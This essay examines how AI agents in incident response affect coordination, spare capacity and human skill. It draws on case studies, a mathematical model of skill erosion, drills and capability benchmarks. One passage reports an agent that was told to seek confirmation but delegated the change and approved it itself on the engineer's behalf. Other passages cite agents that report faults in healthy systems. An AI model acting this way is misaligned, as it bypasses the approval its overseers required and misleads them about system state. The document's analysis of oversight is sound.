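Most serious incidents need several people, because nobody knows the whole system. The owners of an overloaded database can see that the pattern of requests has changed, but only the team that sends the requests can explain why. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein argues that agents help with diagnosis and repair but not with managing the people responding. A manager has to keep track of who is pursuing which explanation, bring newcomers up to date and notice when somebody is stuck. An agent can summarise the situation when asked, but the summary soon goes out of date.

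Hochstein also expects any single agent to fixate, which means sticking with one explanation after it has stopped being useful. People do this too, as the pipeline operators in Michigan did for 17 hours. The usual protection is a colleague who asks how the team knows the problem isn't something else. Palcuie's two stories fit this view, since in one the agent widened the engineer's search and in the other the engineer corrected the agent.

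Reed explains why agents can be hard to work with in an incident. People can see what a human teammate is paying attention to, redirect them, and predict roughly what they will do, all of which can be harder with an agent. In one of his examples, an engineer told an agent to ask for confirmation before changing a phrase. The agent passed the job to a second agent and then approved the result itself, on the engineer's behalf. In another, an AI tool interrupted an incident discussion to say that two people were away from their desks and would be back soon, which it presented as a useful finding from the company's records.

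However, some agents have begun to help with coordination. Participants at the 2017 workshop said requests for status updates had made past responses harder. Anthropic now has an agent that gathers information from all current incidents and posts a report that anyone in the company can read, so people don't have to interrupt the engineers.

People may get worse at managing incidents even if agents never learn to do it. When an agent resolves an incident alone, engineers don't practise coordinating with each other. They would then have fewer chances to learn who knows what and how their colleagues behave under pressure, and they would first work together in the hardest cases.

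### Where the saved time goes

An agent that clears routine incidents should leave people with more slack, but resilience engineers doubt that the slack will last. According to what they call the law of stretched systems, organisations soon use any gain in capacity to produce more, so people end up as busy as before. In the slides for the 2023 talk *Why this stuff is hard*, Hochstein connects the law to Woods's premise that resources are finite. Managers face constant pressure to deliver new features, and spare time looks like a resource they could use for this.

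The law is a generalisation from experience, and it doesn't specify how quickly the slack disappears. SNAFUcatchers saw a mild form of this loss in 2017. All the engineers at the workshop considered postmortems essential, but they described pressure to spend less on them.

Anthropic's experience with agents fits the law fairly well. In an earlier Anthropic study of its own staff, employees reported spending somewhat less time on most kinds of task but producing considerably more. According to Allwork.Space, nobody would otherwise have done about 27% of the work they did with AI. Malhotra reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that only agents can keep the testing system in step with that output. So some of the capacity that the on-call agent adds goes to handling work that other agents create.

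People also have to supervise the agents. Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* discusses a 2026 study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, which found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer or researcher would need an estimated 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week. They don't need to read all of it, but someone has to decide which parts matter. Infrastructure staff spent 29% of their time managing and coordinating agents, more than any other group.

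Evidence from other companies is similar. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* summarises two studies from 2026. In one, Ranganathan and Ye followed about 200 employees of a technology company for eight months after it introduced generative AI. The employees took on more kinds of work, did more things at once and let work spread into their breaks.

In the other study, Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 1,500 workers. Those who had to monitor AI closely reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose use of AI was less demanding. But people who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks reported less burnout.

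These are self-reports, and few of the workers respond to incidents. The people whom employers ask to monitor AI may also have more demanding jobs, in which case the monitoring would not explain all of their fatigue. Still, the contrast between close monitoring and removing repetitive work is plausible for on-call engineers. Palcuie describes being woken at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30, then having to look presentable at a morning meeting. An agent that handles both alerts lets the engineer sleep, which provides slack for a serious outage the next day. The engineer gets much less slack if the agent wakes them to approve each step.

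### How staffing changes the result

The effect on slack also depends on what managers do with the people whose work the agent takes over. Suppose ten people, who can each handle one unit of load, carry eight units between them, and an agent then takes over three of those units.

| | Load on people | Spare capacity | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, no agent | 8 | 2 | Does not apply |
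| Ten people with the agent | 5 | 5 | 2 spare |
| Ten people with the agent and three units of new work | 8 | 2 | 1 short |
| Six people with the agent | 5 | 1 | 2 short |

If the organisation keeps all ten people, spare capacity rises from two units to five, and the team can lose the agent and be no worse off than before. If it cuts the team to six, spare capacity falls to one unit. The six people look efficient on ordinary days, but they are two short when the agent fails. Even with the agent running normally, they are one short if a surprise creates two units of work that the agent can't do.

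The third row shows the law of stretched systems. The team still has its original two units to spare, so nobody feels overworked, but it can no longer handle the whole load without the agent. This is less serious than cutting staff if the new work can wait, because a team can put aside a new feature during an outage, but a team that has shrunk to six can't recall four colleagues that afternoon.

Supervision and lost skill both reduce spare capacity. If supervising the agent takes one unit, the team of ten has four to spare and the team of six has none. If the agent fails and its three units take people 25% more effort because they are out of practice, the team of six is 2.75 units short. The team of ten still has 1.25 to spare, so slack can partly make up for a loss of expertise.

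The example understates what an agent can do because it fixes the agent's capacity. Palcuie points out that Claude can run many investigations in parallel. In a flood of familiar incidents, an agent might do far more than three units of work, and six people might be enough. The danger is that this extra capacity can vanish all at once, as it does when Claude goes down and Palcuie's team has to repair it without its help.

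Teams can prepare for this. In another of the 2017 cases, the broken system was the one the engineers normally used to make changes. They had arranged a fallback beforehand and used it to make the repair.

There is little evidence yet on how organisations will choose. Palcuie says his team is hiring, which he offers as proof that Claude can't do the team's job. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was hiring fewer junior engineers, because managers wanted people with good judgment who could work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. He also quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who says AI allowed it to cut middle managers and give each remaining manager more people. Managers do much of an organisation's coordination, so cuts like these may remove slack that doesn't show up in a count of engineers.

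### A reserve built on purpose

Some organisations manage to protect slack. *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Allspaw, Long and Cook, 2021) describes a company that had suffered a run of complex, overlapping incidents. Each development team had its own engineer on call, but these engineers could not cope with problems that crossed several teams, and some were burning out. Several experienced people then set up a support group that anyone in the company could call.

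The group began with eight engineers and engineering managers from different teams. Each was on call one week in eight and planned lighter, interruptible work for that week. Their own teams kept the same workload, and the company accepted the lost output in return for always having one expert available. A team of five with one member in the group lost about 2.5% of its working time.

Some incidents ended sooner, and the first responders were less anxious because they knew help would come. Serious incidents also disrupted less work. Many senior engineers used to drop what they were doing to help, but now they could carry on unless the group needed them.

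In the first version of the arrangement, responders often called for help late or not at all, because they were absorbed in the problem or too confident. A member of the group therefore wrote a program that called the support engineer automatically when an incident lasted too long or was severe enough. Members also began to leave, so those who stayed were on call more often. The company responded with training, apprenticeships, financial incentives and limits on how long people served, and it excused members from their own teams' on-call duty.

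In the original case study, *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response* (2021), Cook and Long call the ability to borrow capacity from other units a hallmark of resilient systems. They say the arrangement suited a company whose incidents were neither too rare nor too frequent, lasted from minutes to hours, and ranged from minor to major. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the support group. It does show that an organisation under pressure can set aside slack and preserve it, although people had to keep repairing the arrangement.

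An agent that clears most incidents could take a company outside those conditions. The support engineers would see fewer incidents, nearly all of them difficult, and managers might question paying for people who were seldom called. In Cook and Long's case, the engineer on call usually followed every incident in progress, including those others were handling, and so could step in quickly. Support engineers could follow an agent's incidents the same way only if the agent worked slowly and openly enough for a person to keep up.

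## Would anyone notice the loss, and can it be undone?

When an agent clears most incidents, the organisation's figures usually improve, and managers seldom look for a problem when the figures are good. Suppose people used to handle every incident and succeeded 90% of the time. An agent then takes over 90% of the incidents and succeeds in 99% of them, while the people, now out of practice, succeed in only 70% of the rest. The overall success rate still rises from 90% to 96%. The incidents that reach people are probably also harder than before, so even a manager who looked at people's results separately could not easily tell whether they had become less skilled.

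### A loss that stayed hidden for years

An accounting firm in Northern Europe discovered such a loss only after it got rid of the software responsible. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and again in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm's accountants had to report how much value their clients' buildings, machines and cars lost each year. The country's tax rules and accounting rules treat this depreciation differently, and the differences can build up over the years into a mismatch that is hard to trace. For at least seven years, a program did the calculations and filled in the tax forms.

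The program was very reliable. Tax officials had fewer questions than before, and the program had often prepared an answer for the accountant to copy. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date and encouraged the others to attend training, but nobody tested what the accountants knew. One accountant recalled tuning out during training because the program would apply the new rules anyway.

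In 2015 the firm's managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that did much less. The accountants could not say which features they needed, because they did not know everything the old program had done. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The old program had allocated certain depreciation differences automatically, and nobody had done this since it was removed. The employee responsible for the team's knowledge had already left, so the firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker.

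Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two self-reinforcing loops. In the first, accountants who relied on the program became complacent, paid less attention to the task and lost skill, which made the task harder to do by hand and so increased their reliance. In the second, the program improved the firm's results, so managers saw no need to enforce training, and the accountants paid even less attention. The program's reliability helped drive both loops, because the accountants would have had to keep checking it if it had failed more often.

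The evidence for these loops comes from 25 interviews with 16 people. Only four of them had experienced the loss themselves, and those four described it afterwards. At least one accountant had never learned the manual method, so the case mixes skills that decayed with skills that were never learned. The program also followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. The case is more convincing evidence of how easily a loss can go unnoticed. Tax officials, auditors and clients all looked at the firm's output, and none had reason to complain while the program was running.

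### A model in which lost capacity does not return

If a loss of skill feeds on itself, it could reach a point where it is very hard to reverse. Battu has worked out the conditions for this in a mathematical model with four main quantities:

- Adaptive capacity, *z*, runs from 0 to 1.
- Exploration, *s*, also runs from 0 to 1. It stands for how much people diagnose problems, test ideas and try alternatives themselves.
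- AI use, *a*, runs from 0 to 1 as well.
- The substitution coefficient, *α*, is the amount of exploration that each unit of AI use displaces. It can be negative if AI leads people to explore more.

Exploration equals its level without AI, *s*₀, minus the part that AI displaces, so *s* = *s*₀ − *αa*. Capacity then changes over time according to this equation:

d*z*/d*t* = *η s z*^*γ* (1 − *z*) − *ρ* (1 − *s*) *z*

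The part before the minus sign is growth. People build capacity by exploring, at a rate that depends on *η*, and growth slows as capacity approaches its maximum of 1. The rest is decay, which depends on the rate *ρ* and speeds up when people explore less. The exponent *γ* determines how much people need existing capacity to build more. Battu assumes *γ* is above 1, because people rebuilding a weak skill often need mentors, established routines and some competence to start from. A team that has lost all of these would learn little from an hour of exploration.

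Battu's illustration uses *η* = 4, *ρ* = 1, *γ* = 2, *s*₀ = 0.85 and *α* = 0.60. With these values, growth equals decay and capacity *z* stays constant when *z*(1 − *z*) = (1 − *s*)/(4*s*), where *s* is exploration. The left side peaks at 0.25, when *z* = 0.5. The right side reaches 0.25 when exploration falls to 0.50. Below that level of exploration, decay exceeds growth at every level of capacity, so capacity declines towards zero. Exploration falls to 0.50 when AI use reaches about 0.58, since 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.58 is roughly 0.50.

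The table shows what happens to capacity if AI use stays at a given level.

| AI use | Exploration | Capacity declines towards zero if it starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.58 (critical level) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | Any level | It never settles above zero |

The model therefore produces hysteresis, meaning that an effect persists after its cause has gone. Suppose an organisation uses AI so heavily that capacity falls to 0.03, and then stops using it. Exploration returns to 0.85, but capacity keeps declining because it is below the threshold of 0.046. To recover, the organisation would have to retrain people until capacity was above the threshold, or temporarily make exploration more frequent or more productive.

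But 0.046 is a very low threshold. A team whose normal capacity is 0.95 would have to lose about 95% of it before removing the AI would no longer restore it. A team that never raised its AI use above 0.50 would not fall below 0.71 and could always recover. The threshold is higher where people explored little to begin with. If *s*₀ were 0.55, for instance because older automation already did most of the diagnosis, the threshold would be 0.29 even without any AI.

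Battu chose these values to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data, so 0.58 is not a safe limit for any real workplace. Nobody knows how to measure a team's capacity on this scale.

The tipping point also depends on the assumption that *γ* is above 1. If *γ* were exactly 1 and the other values stayed the same, capacity would settle at 0.25 under full AI use and return to about 0.96 after the AI was gone. Battu notes that values below 1 also produce smooth recovery. So the model shows that a permanent loss could happen if people can barely relearn a skill once they have lost most of it, but it provides no evidence that relearning is that hard.

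Another part of the model explains, without relying on a tipping point, why a loss of adaptive capacity might go unnoticed. Battu treats an organisation's current way of working as a valley in a landscape. In normal times the organisation only has to stay near the bottom, which takes no adaptive capacity. After conditions change, it may have to cross a ridge to reach a better valley, and its chance of crossing depends exponentially on that capacity.

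At an AI use of 0.50, capacity is a quarter lower than without AI. The equations imply that this would reduce the rate of crossing by roughly 83% for a ridge with a height of 5 in the model's units, and by 97% for one twice as high. Routine work would look the same. This too is an assumption about how capacity works, but researchers can look for its effects: a team that has lost capacity should do almost as well as before on familiar problems and much worse on problems that require a different approach.

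Even an employer who knew about the loss might accept it. Battu argues that employers will use more AI than is best for society because some of the benefit of capable people goes to others, for example when those people train colleagues who later work elsewhere. This follows if employers value future capacity less than society does, though the model doesn't show how large the difference is.

Battu also proposes an experiment that could refute the model. Researchers would bring teams to the same level of AI use, some after years of heavy use and others after years of light use, and then give them all an unfamiliar problem. If the teams did equally well, the idea of a stock of capacity that people build up and run down would be unnecessary.

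### How quickly people relearn

The accountants did recover. They studied the tax rules and the old program's manual, and worked out the program's logic from its spreadsheets and old client records. The firm held workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory, and the accountants wrote manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues saw a clear rise in skill, although they judged this from interviews, not tests.

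This is consistent with Battu, since the firm retrained its people as the model recommends. But they needed a lot of help, including the program's old output to copy, consultants who knew the method, and courses that other people could teach. If every firm had used the same program for thirty years, those consultants and teachers might not have existed. The assumption that *γ* is above 1 is therefore more plausible for a whole profession than for one firm.

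Frimpong (2026) says in *AI Debris* that organisations often expect people's abilities to return by themselves once an AI system is gone. The paper's evidence for this is largely the 2018 study of the accountants. Frimpong also notes that journalists reported in detail why Amazon abandoned a hiring tool, but that no independently verified account exists of how the tool had affected recruiters' judgment. Few researchers study organisations after they switch a system off, so we have little evidence about recovery at work.

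*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. After people stopped practising, they lost half of their gains in accuracy in about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed in about 13 months. According to the paper, researchers must separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test, because every attempt is also practice.

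A small study of surgical training shows how fast this relearning can be. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course. The students had to sew up a slit in a tiny silicone tube with 12 stitches, then do it again after a break of about five minutes.

| | End of course | One year later |
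|---|---|---|
| Median time | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes |
| Median errors | 42 | 56 |
| Median quality score (4 to 12) | 9 | 7 |

On the second attempt, the students were as fast as at the end of the course. They also made fewer errors and their quality scores rose, but quality remained clearly below its end-of-course level. The students had practiced some stitches before the test at the end of the course but not before the one a year later, so the lack of a warm-up may explain part of the apparent loss. But an engineer woken by an outage doesn't get a warm-up, so the first attempt is probably the better guide to how people perform when surprised.

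People can also relearn skills after much longer gaps. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, studied soldiers who had left active duty up to ten years earlier and volunteered for a mobilisation exercise. They had five days of retraining. Time away had no consistent effect on how much they knew before retraining, how much they improved, or how well they did the practical tasks.

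Their experience before they left mattered more. After the retraining, 75% of those who had served a full tour reached the required score on a knowledge test, compared with 53% of those who had done only their initial training. Soldiers who scored in the upper half on the army's aptitude test also did much better than the rest. The study covered skills that follow a set procedure, and Wisher and colleagues caution against applying the results to other kinds of skills.

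If the same is true of operators, a senior engineer who has not diagnosed a fault for three years may need only a few days to regain the skill, while a colleague who has always had an agent may need much longer. An organisation that still has experienced people could therefore treat skill decay as manageable, but this becomes less safe as those people retire. Even while they remain, it is unsafe for events that leave no time to relearn. Five days of retraining would help if an agent's supplier went bankrupt, but not during an hour-long outage.

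The figures for decay also give a rough timescale for Battu's model, if we assume that people who do no exploration lose half their capacity in 6.5 months, the half-life for accuracy. With Battu's other values, an organisation that went straight to full AI use would reach the point of no return in about four years. After one year its capacity would be about 0.5, and if it then stopped using AI it would need about another year to get back to 0.9. After three years its capacity would be about 0.1, and recovery would take more than four years. In this model, then, recovery becomes much slower well before the loss is permanent. A half-life for stitching or typing may be quite wrong for diagnosis, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern.

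### How an organisation could find out

The most direct test is an unaided drill. The organisation switches the agent off in a safe copy of the system, introduces a fault and records whether people find the cause and how long they take. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* recommends that less experienced workers do tasks like this periodically, to show whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill.

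A single drill shows only how good people are now. To find out whether they have got worse, an organisation needs results from before the agent arrived or from similar people who don't use one. Organisations that already use agents have often missed the chance to collect those earlier results. Organisations should also score first attempts separately, because people may recover a lot of skill during the drill.

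Drills should include unfamiliar faults as well as routine ones, because Battu's model predicts that the loss will appear mainly when operators face unfamiliar faults. The accountants would probably have failed even a routine drill. If they had worked without the program for half a day at any time before 2015, the firm would have learned what its staff could no longer do.

A team's slack also needs testing. When the agent is off, a manager can see how fast unfinished work piles up, which tasks people can postpone and whether colleagues from other teams are free to help. For difficult cases, *Human Resilience in the AI Era* suggests asking afterwards who supplied the useful correction and how long it took to reach that person. If the answer is always the same specialist, the team may look well coordinated but would be in trouble without that person.

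A drill can also measure how long people take to work out what is happening in the system. Every few minutes, an observer could ask the engineer which parts are failing, what the agent has changed since yesterday and what will happen if nobody acts. An engineer who takes 25 minutes to answer correctly but then fixes the fault quickly has probably kept the skill but lost track of the system. Better handover notes might help with that. An engineer who answers correctly after five minutes but still can't choose a safe fix needs something else, such as practice.

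Organisations already have other evidence, though it is harder to interpret. An agent's logs may record how often people override it and how long they spend reviewing its proposals. If the average review falls from 40 seconds to 8 over six months, the reviewers may have developed what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and stopped paying close attention. But the agent may also have improved or started to propose smaller changes, or the reviewers may have learned where to look.

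Comparing the review times in the logs for different actions is more informative than averaging them. People who are still reading carefully should spend longer on a risky database change than on a routine restart. If they spend eight seconds on each, they probably aren't reading either one. A low override rate is worrying only if the agent made mistakes that people should have caught, and the logs don't record how many of those there were.

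Planted errors solve that problem because the organisation knows which proposals are wrong. It can add a plausible but faulty proposal to the normal queue, block it from taking effect, and see whether the reviewer notices the fault. It should also count how often the same reviewers reject good proposals, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

Testing reviewers with planted errors gives imprecise results unless many errors are planted. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 92%. But if an agent makes five real mistakes a month and managers add 20 more, reviewers may become more alert than usual. They may also learn to recognise the planted errors by their style, and get better at the test without getting better at finding real mistakes.

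### Stress tests with failing AI

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a standard way to do such tests. Researchers measure how well people perform, then worsen the AI's advice in a controlled way and measure how far performance falls and how much it recovers. They divide each later score by the starting score, so that people who were weak to begin with don't look as if the AI's failure had harmed them.

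Liu applied the method to data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 people. In one, people chose chess moves with advice from an AI whose accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. Just before the drop, they made good moves 69.6% of the time. That rate fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and rose to 32.8% in the last five. These are 30% and 47% of the rate just before the drop, or 38.5% on average.

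The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not get worse in the same way. They could still play as well as before, but they let bad advice change their minds. An unaided drill would have missed this problem, so organisations need to test people both unaided and with bad advice. But the starting score came from a period when the advice was good, so part of the fall reflects the loss of useful help and would have happened even if people had ignored the bad advice.

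Two of the other experiments compared people's judgments before and after wrong advice. The advice reduced the share of correct answers from 51% to 34% in a task about art, and from 51% to 44% in one where medical professionals assessed skin conditions. The people who resisted wrong advice best in the art task also tended to do worse when the advice was right, probably because some of them distrusted the AI whatever it told them. Liu therefore recommends that researchers always report how people respond to both right and wrong advice.

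In another experiment, some participants received a tutorial that made them better at judging their own performance but no better at coping with wrong advice. An organisation that judges its training by how well people know their own limits could therefore be misled.

Liu's framework is useful for comparing two designs of the same tool, but all the experiments were too short to show what happens to people after months of working with an agent. The method could also hide a slow decline if an organisation updated the starting score at each test. Suppose an engineer could diagnose 80% of faults alone before the agent arrived and only 50% two years later. If the agent then begins to give bad advice and the engineer's score falls to 40%, the engineer has kept four-fifths of the recent starting score but only half of the original one. To detect skill decay, the organisation has to compare every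 later score with the original.

### What people do when they know they are being measured

Logs of how long each person spent on each approval could help an organisation find out whether oversight still works, but a manager could also use them to rank staff or decide whom to dismiss. People who suspect this will try to look good. They can leave a proposal open while they do something else, override the agent on harmless details or ask a colleague for help before a drill. After a few months the figures might show careful reviewing that isn't happening.

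Surveillance can also discourage the behaviour that keeps people capable. Halldale reported that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off an alert in their airline's monitoring system. An engineer might similarly let the agent handle a fault that would have been good practice, to avoid having a slow manual repair recorded in the logs. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* cites Amy Edmondson's study of 51 manufacturing teams, which found more learning behaviour in teams whose members felt safe to speak up. The result is a correlation, but people who fear punishment have an obvious reason not to report a near miss.

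An organisation can reduce these problems by keeping the results out of performance reviews, reporting them only for whole teams and deleting the individual records soon. This offers little protection in a team of five, where everyone can guess who made the mistake. Occasional drills are less intrusive than constant logging and probably more informative. People may prepare for a drill if they know its date, so the organisation could announce only the month.

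Whole teams can also cheat if a manager who needs good results chooses faults they have already practised. They will do well for the same reason the 747 pilots handled familiar emergencies well. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the faults and keep them secret until the drill.

### Why waiting for real surprises fails

Some managers may prefer to skip artificial tests and judge their people by how they handle real surprises. No test is as realistic, but real surprises are too rare to rely on.

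Suppose a team handles 90% of surprises successfully before it starts using an agent, and only 70% some years later. Its failure rate has tripled, but to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the organisation would need about 62 surprises from each period. At four surprises a year, each period would have to last more than 15 years. Even if the success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the organisation would need about 20 surprises from each period, which would take five years per period.

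A manager can learn almost nothing about a team's skill from a single year of results. A team with a 70% success rate has a 24% chance of handling all four of its surprises well, while a team that still has a 90% success rate has a 34% chance of failing at least once. A manager who reacted to each year's results would often reassure a team that had lost skill and retrain one that hadn't.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes. Over 15 years, most of the team would leave and the organisation would replace the agent many times. By the time the organisation had enough data to be confident, the result would describe people and software it no longer had. Surprises also differ in difficulty, so a bad run could be due to harder problems.

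Organisations could get an answer sooner by pooling their records. Twenty similar teams with four surprises a year each would together have 62 in a little over nine months. The organisations would have to agree on what counts as a surprise and as a success. They would also have to share details of their failures, which companies are often reluctant to do. Differences between the teams would make the result less certain.

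Drills produce results faster still. If five engineers each did one a month, the team would have 60 results in a year. These would be less informative than results from 60 different people, because one weak engineer would account for a fifth of them. Monthly drills would also give the engineers practice, which might leave little loss to detect.

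## Could agents make people more adaptable, or make their skill unnecessary?

The worry about lost practice could be mistaken in two ways. Working with agents might make people better at handling surprises, or agents might come to handle them so well that people no longer need to.

### What support workers could do when their AI failed

People learn slowly and unreliably from everyday adjustments. On-call engineers see only the faults that happen during their shifts, and they learn nothing from many of those. An agent that handles the dull faults leaves people more time for hard cases. It can also show a newcomer how the best person on the team would have proceeded, and let people attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. In Battu's model, AI builds adaptive capacity when it leads people to explore more.

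The best evidence for this view comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers for a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which workers could edit or ignore. With it, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled had no significant gain and did slightly worse work. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

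The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, once because an engineer's test crashed it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see what workers could do unaided. During the outages, workers finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had the assistant. They were barely faster if the outage came after one month with the assistant, but clearly faster after three. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. We would expect this if people learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

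But when the assistant was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before. Taken literally, this means people worked faster without the assistant than with it, so the outages may have coincided with easier chats. The outages were also rare, which makes the estimates imprecise. And the researchers knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker had solved the problem. Shorter chats don't necessarily mean more solved problems. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers came back within three days as often as before.

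The support workers also kept practising. On average they used only 38% of the suggestions, and the assistant typically made none in 30% to 40% of chats. An AI agent that resolves an incident by itself leaves people much less to do. So the study is fairly good evidence that people can learn from AI advice, but weak evidence that they learn from work they have handed over to an agent.

### Why a rare problem is not a surprise

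The assistant shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14%, compared with 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. It also helped individuals more with topics they had seldom handled. This looks like an increase in adaptive capacity, because people could deal with problems outside their own experience.

However, a problem that is rare for one worker may be familiar to the company. Few support workers know how to deduct child support from an employee's pay, but somebody had dealt with it before, so the assistant had examples to learn from. When it had too few examples, it made no suggestions, which is likely to happen when a problem is unexpected.

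The outages also don't show how workers would handle an unfamiliar problem. During them, workers were answering ordinary questions about a product that changed little, and half of all chats concerned payroll, taxes or access to accounts. A worker who had memorised a few dozen good replies would have done well. To test adaptability, researchers would need something like a faulty update that made the usual payroll answers wrong. They could then see whether workers noticed, worked out what had changed and stopped giving the old advice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where a product changes quickly, an assistant trained on past chats might spread outdated practices.

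Spreading the best workers' methods may also have a drawback. After the assistant was introduced, the similarity between strong and weak workers' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. This mostly helps on ordinary days, since the weaker workers changed more. But the strongest workers also followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that these workers will contribute fewer original solutions, leaving later versions of the assistant less able to solve new problems. A team could have the same difficulty if everyone has learned the same approach, because nobody would have another to offer when it fails. The researchers found no sign that the assistant was getting worse, and did not test whether teams had fewer ideas.

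### Work that used to be out of reach

Some software developers say AI has broadened the range of work they can take on. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been beyond the developers' reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents.

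Some of these gains would help when something unexpected happens, because people then often have to deal with parts of a system they don't know. One developer had been limited to the back end, the part that users don't see, but could now work on the whole system. Another could start working on unfamiliar code within 30 minutes instead of several days. A third used to settle for the first approach that seemed plausible, but now checked three or four before committing to one. That habit could have helped the pipeline operators in Edmonton, who kept to one wrong explanation for 17 hours.

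Only 8.9% of the invited developers answered the survey, the question covered gains but not losses, and nobody tested what respondents could do. The paper also distinguishes reach from understanding. Developers who work to understand an AI's solution can judge the next one themselves, much as the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned more when they asked about concepts. Those who don't may become what Choudhuri and colleagues call "hollow orchestrators", who still approve the work but can no longer follow it. One respondent expected to miss more of the AI's mistakes as their own knowledge went stale.

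The survey doesn't measure how many developers are on each path, but its results make it plausible that a team with an agent can respond to a wider range of events than it could before. Without the agent, the team can no longer respond to the additional events that its members haven't learned to understand.

### The case that human fallback becomes obsolete

The opposing argument is that people will lose skills but this won't matter for long, because an organisation needs something that can handle surprises, and it doesn't have to be a person. People are often bad at handling surprises, as the pipeline operators and many of the 747 pilots showed. If agents are better at it, keeping engineers in practice wastes money, and letting engineers take over during an outage could make it worse.

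Agents are already good at diagnosing software faults they have not seen before. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested AI models on 90 faults from nine systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, could decide how to investigate, and each named the faulty component as its first answer in about 87% of cases. A random guess would typically have been right about 3% of the time. With a simpler set of tools, Sol was nearly as accurate and needed only 45 seconds per case.

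Prescribing part of the investigation made agents on three less capable models less accurate. They were right in 16% to 53% of cases, compared with 65% to 77% for agents that chose their own steps. In one case, a shop's inventory service stopped receiving requests. It produced no errors, but the shopping-cart service that depended on it produced many. An agent with a prescribed procedure never read the logs and blamed the cart. An agent that chose its own steps searched the logs, found that the cart's connections were being refused, and saw that requests to the inventory service had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none. Eight years earlier, Woods had described catching trouble outside the standard plans as a fundamentally human capability.

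Agents can also work for much longer without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a person, and updated its results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. Engineers take years to become experts, so one trained today as a backup may be preparing to rescue a system far more capable than they are.

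This is a strong argument, but diagnosing a single fault is only part of handling a surprise. Bi and colleagues left out cases with several faults or incomplete data, and their agents did not have to repair anything. In SREGym, an earlier test on live systems, the best agents repaired up to 78.5% of single faults. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the task much harder, with about sixty overlapping faults in an hour. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of them in time, and some left users worse off than if no agent had acted. But these agents used cheaper models, had less than two minutes for each turn, and faced faults that lasted only four to twelve minutes. No engineers took the same test, so we can't say that people would have done better.

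Agents also report faults that don't exist. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) describes a test that included 40 healthy computer networks. Frontier agents from mid-2026 reported a fault in almost every one, unless they had a separate tool for formal reasoning.

AI progress may be slower on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Many fault repairs are easy to check by seeing whether the alert clears. Deciding which customers should lose service first is more open-ended, like designing those tests. Agents may therefore take over diagnosis and repair well before people can trust them with such trade-offs.

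### When losing a skill does no harm

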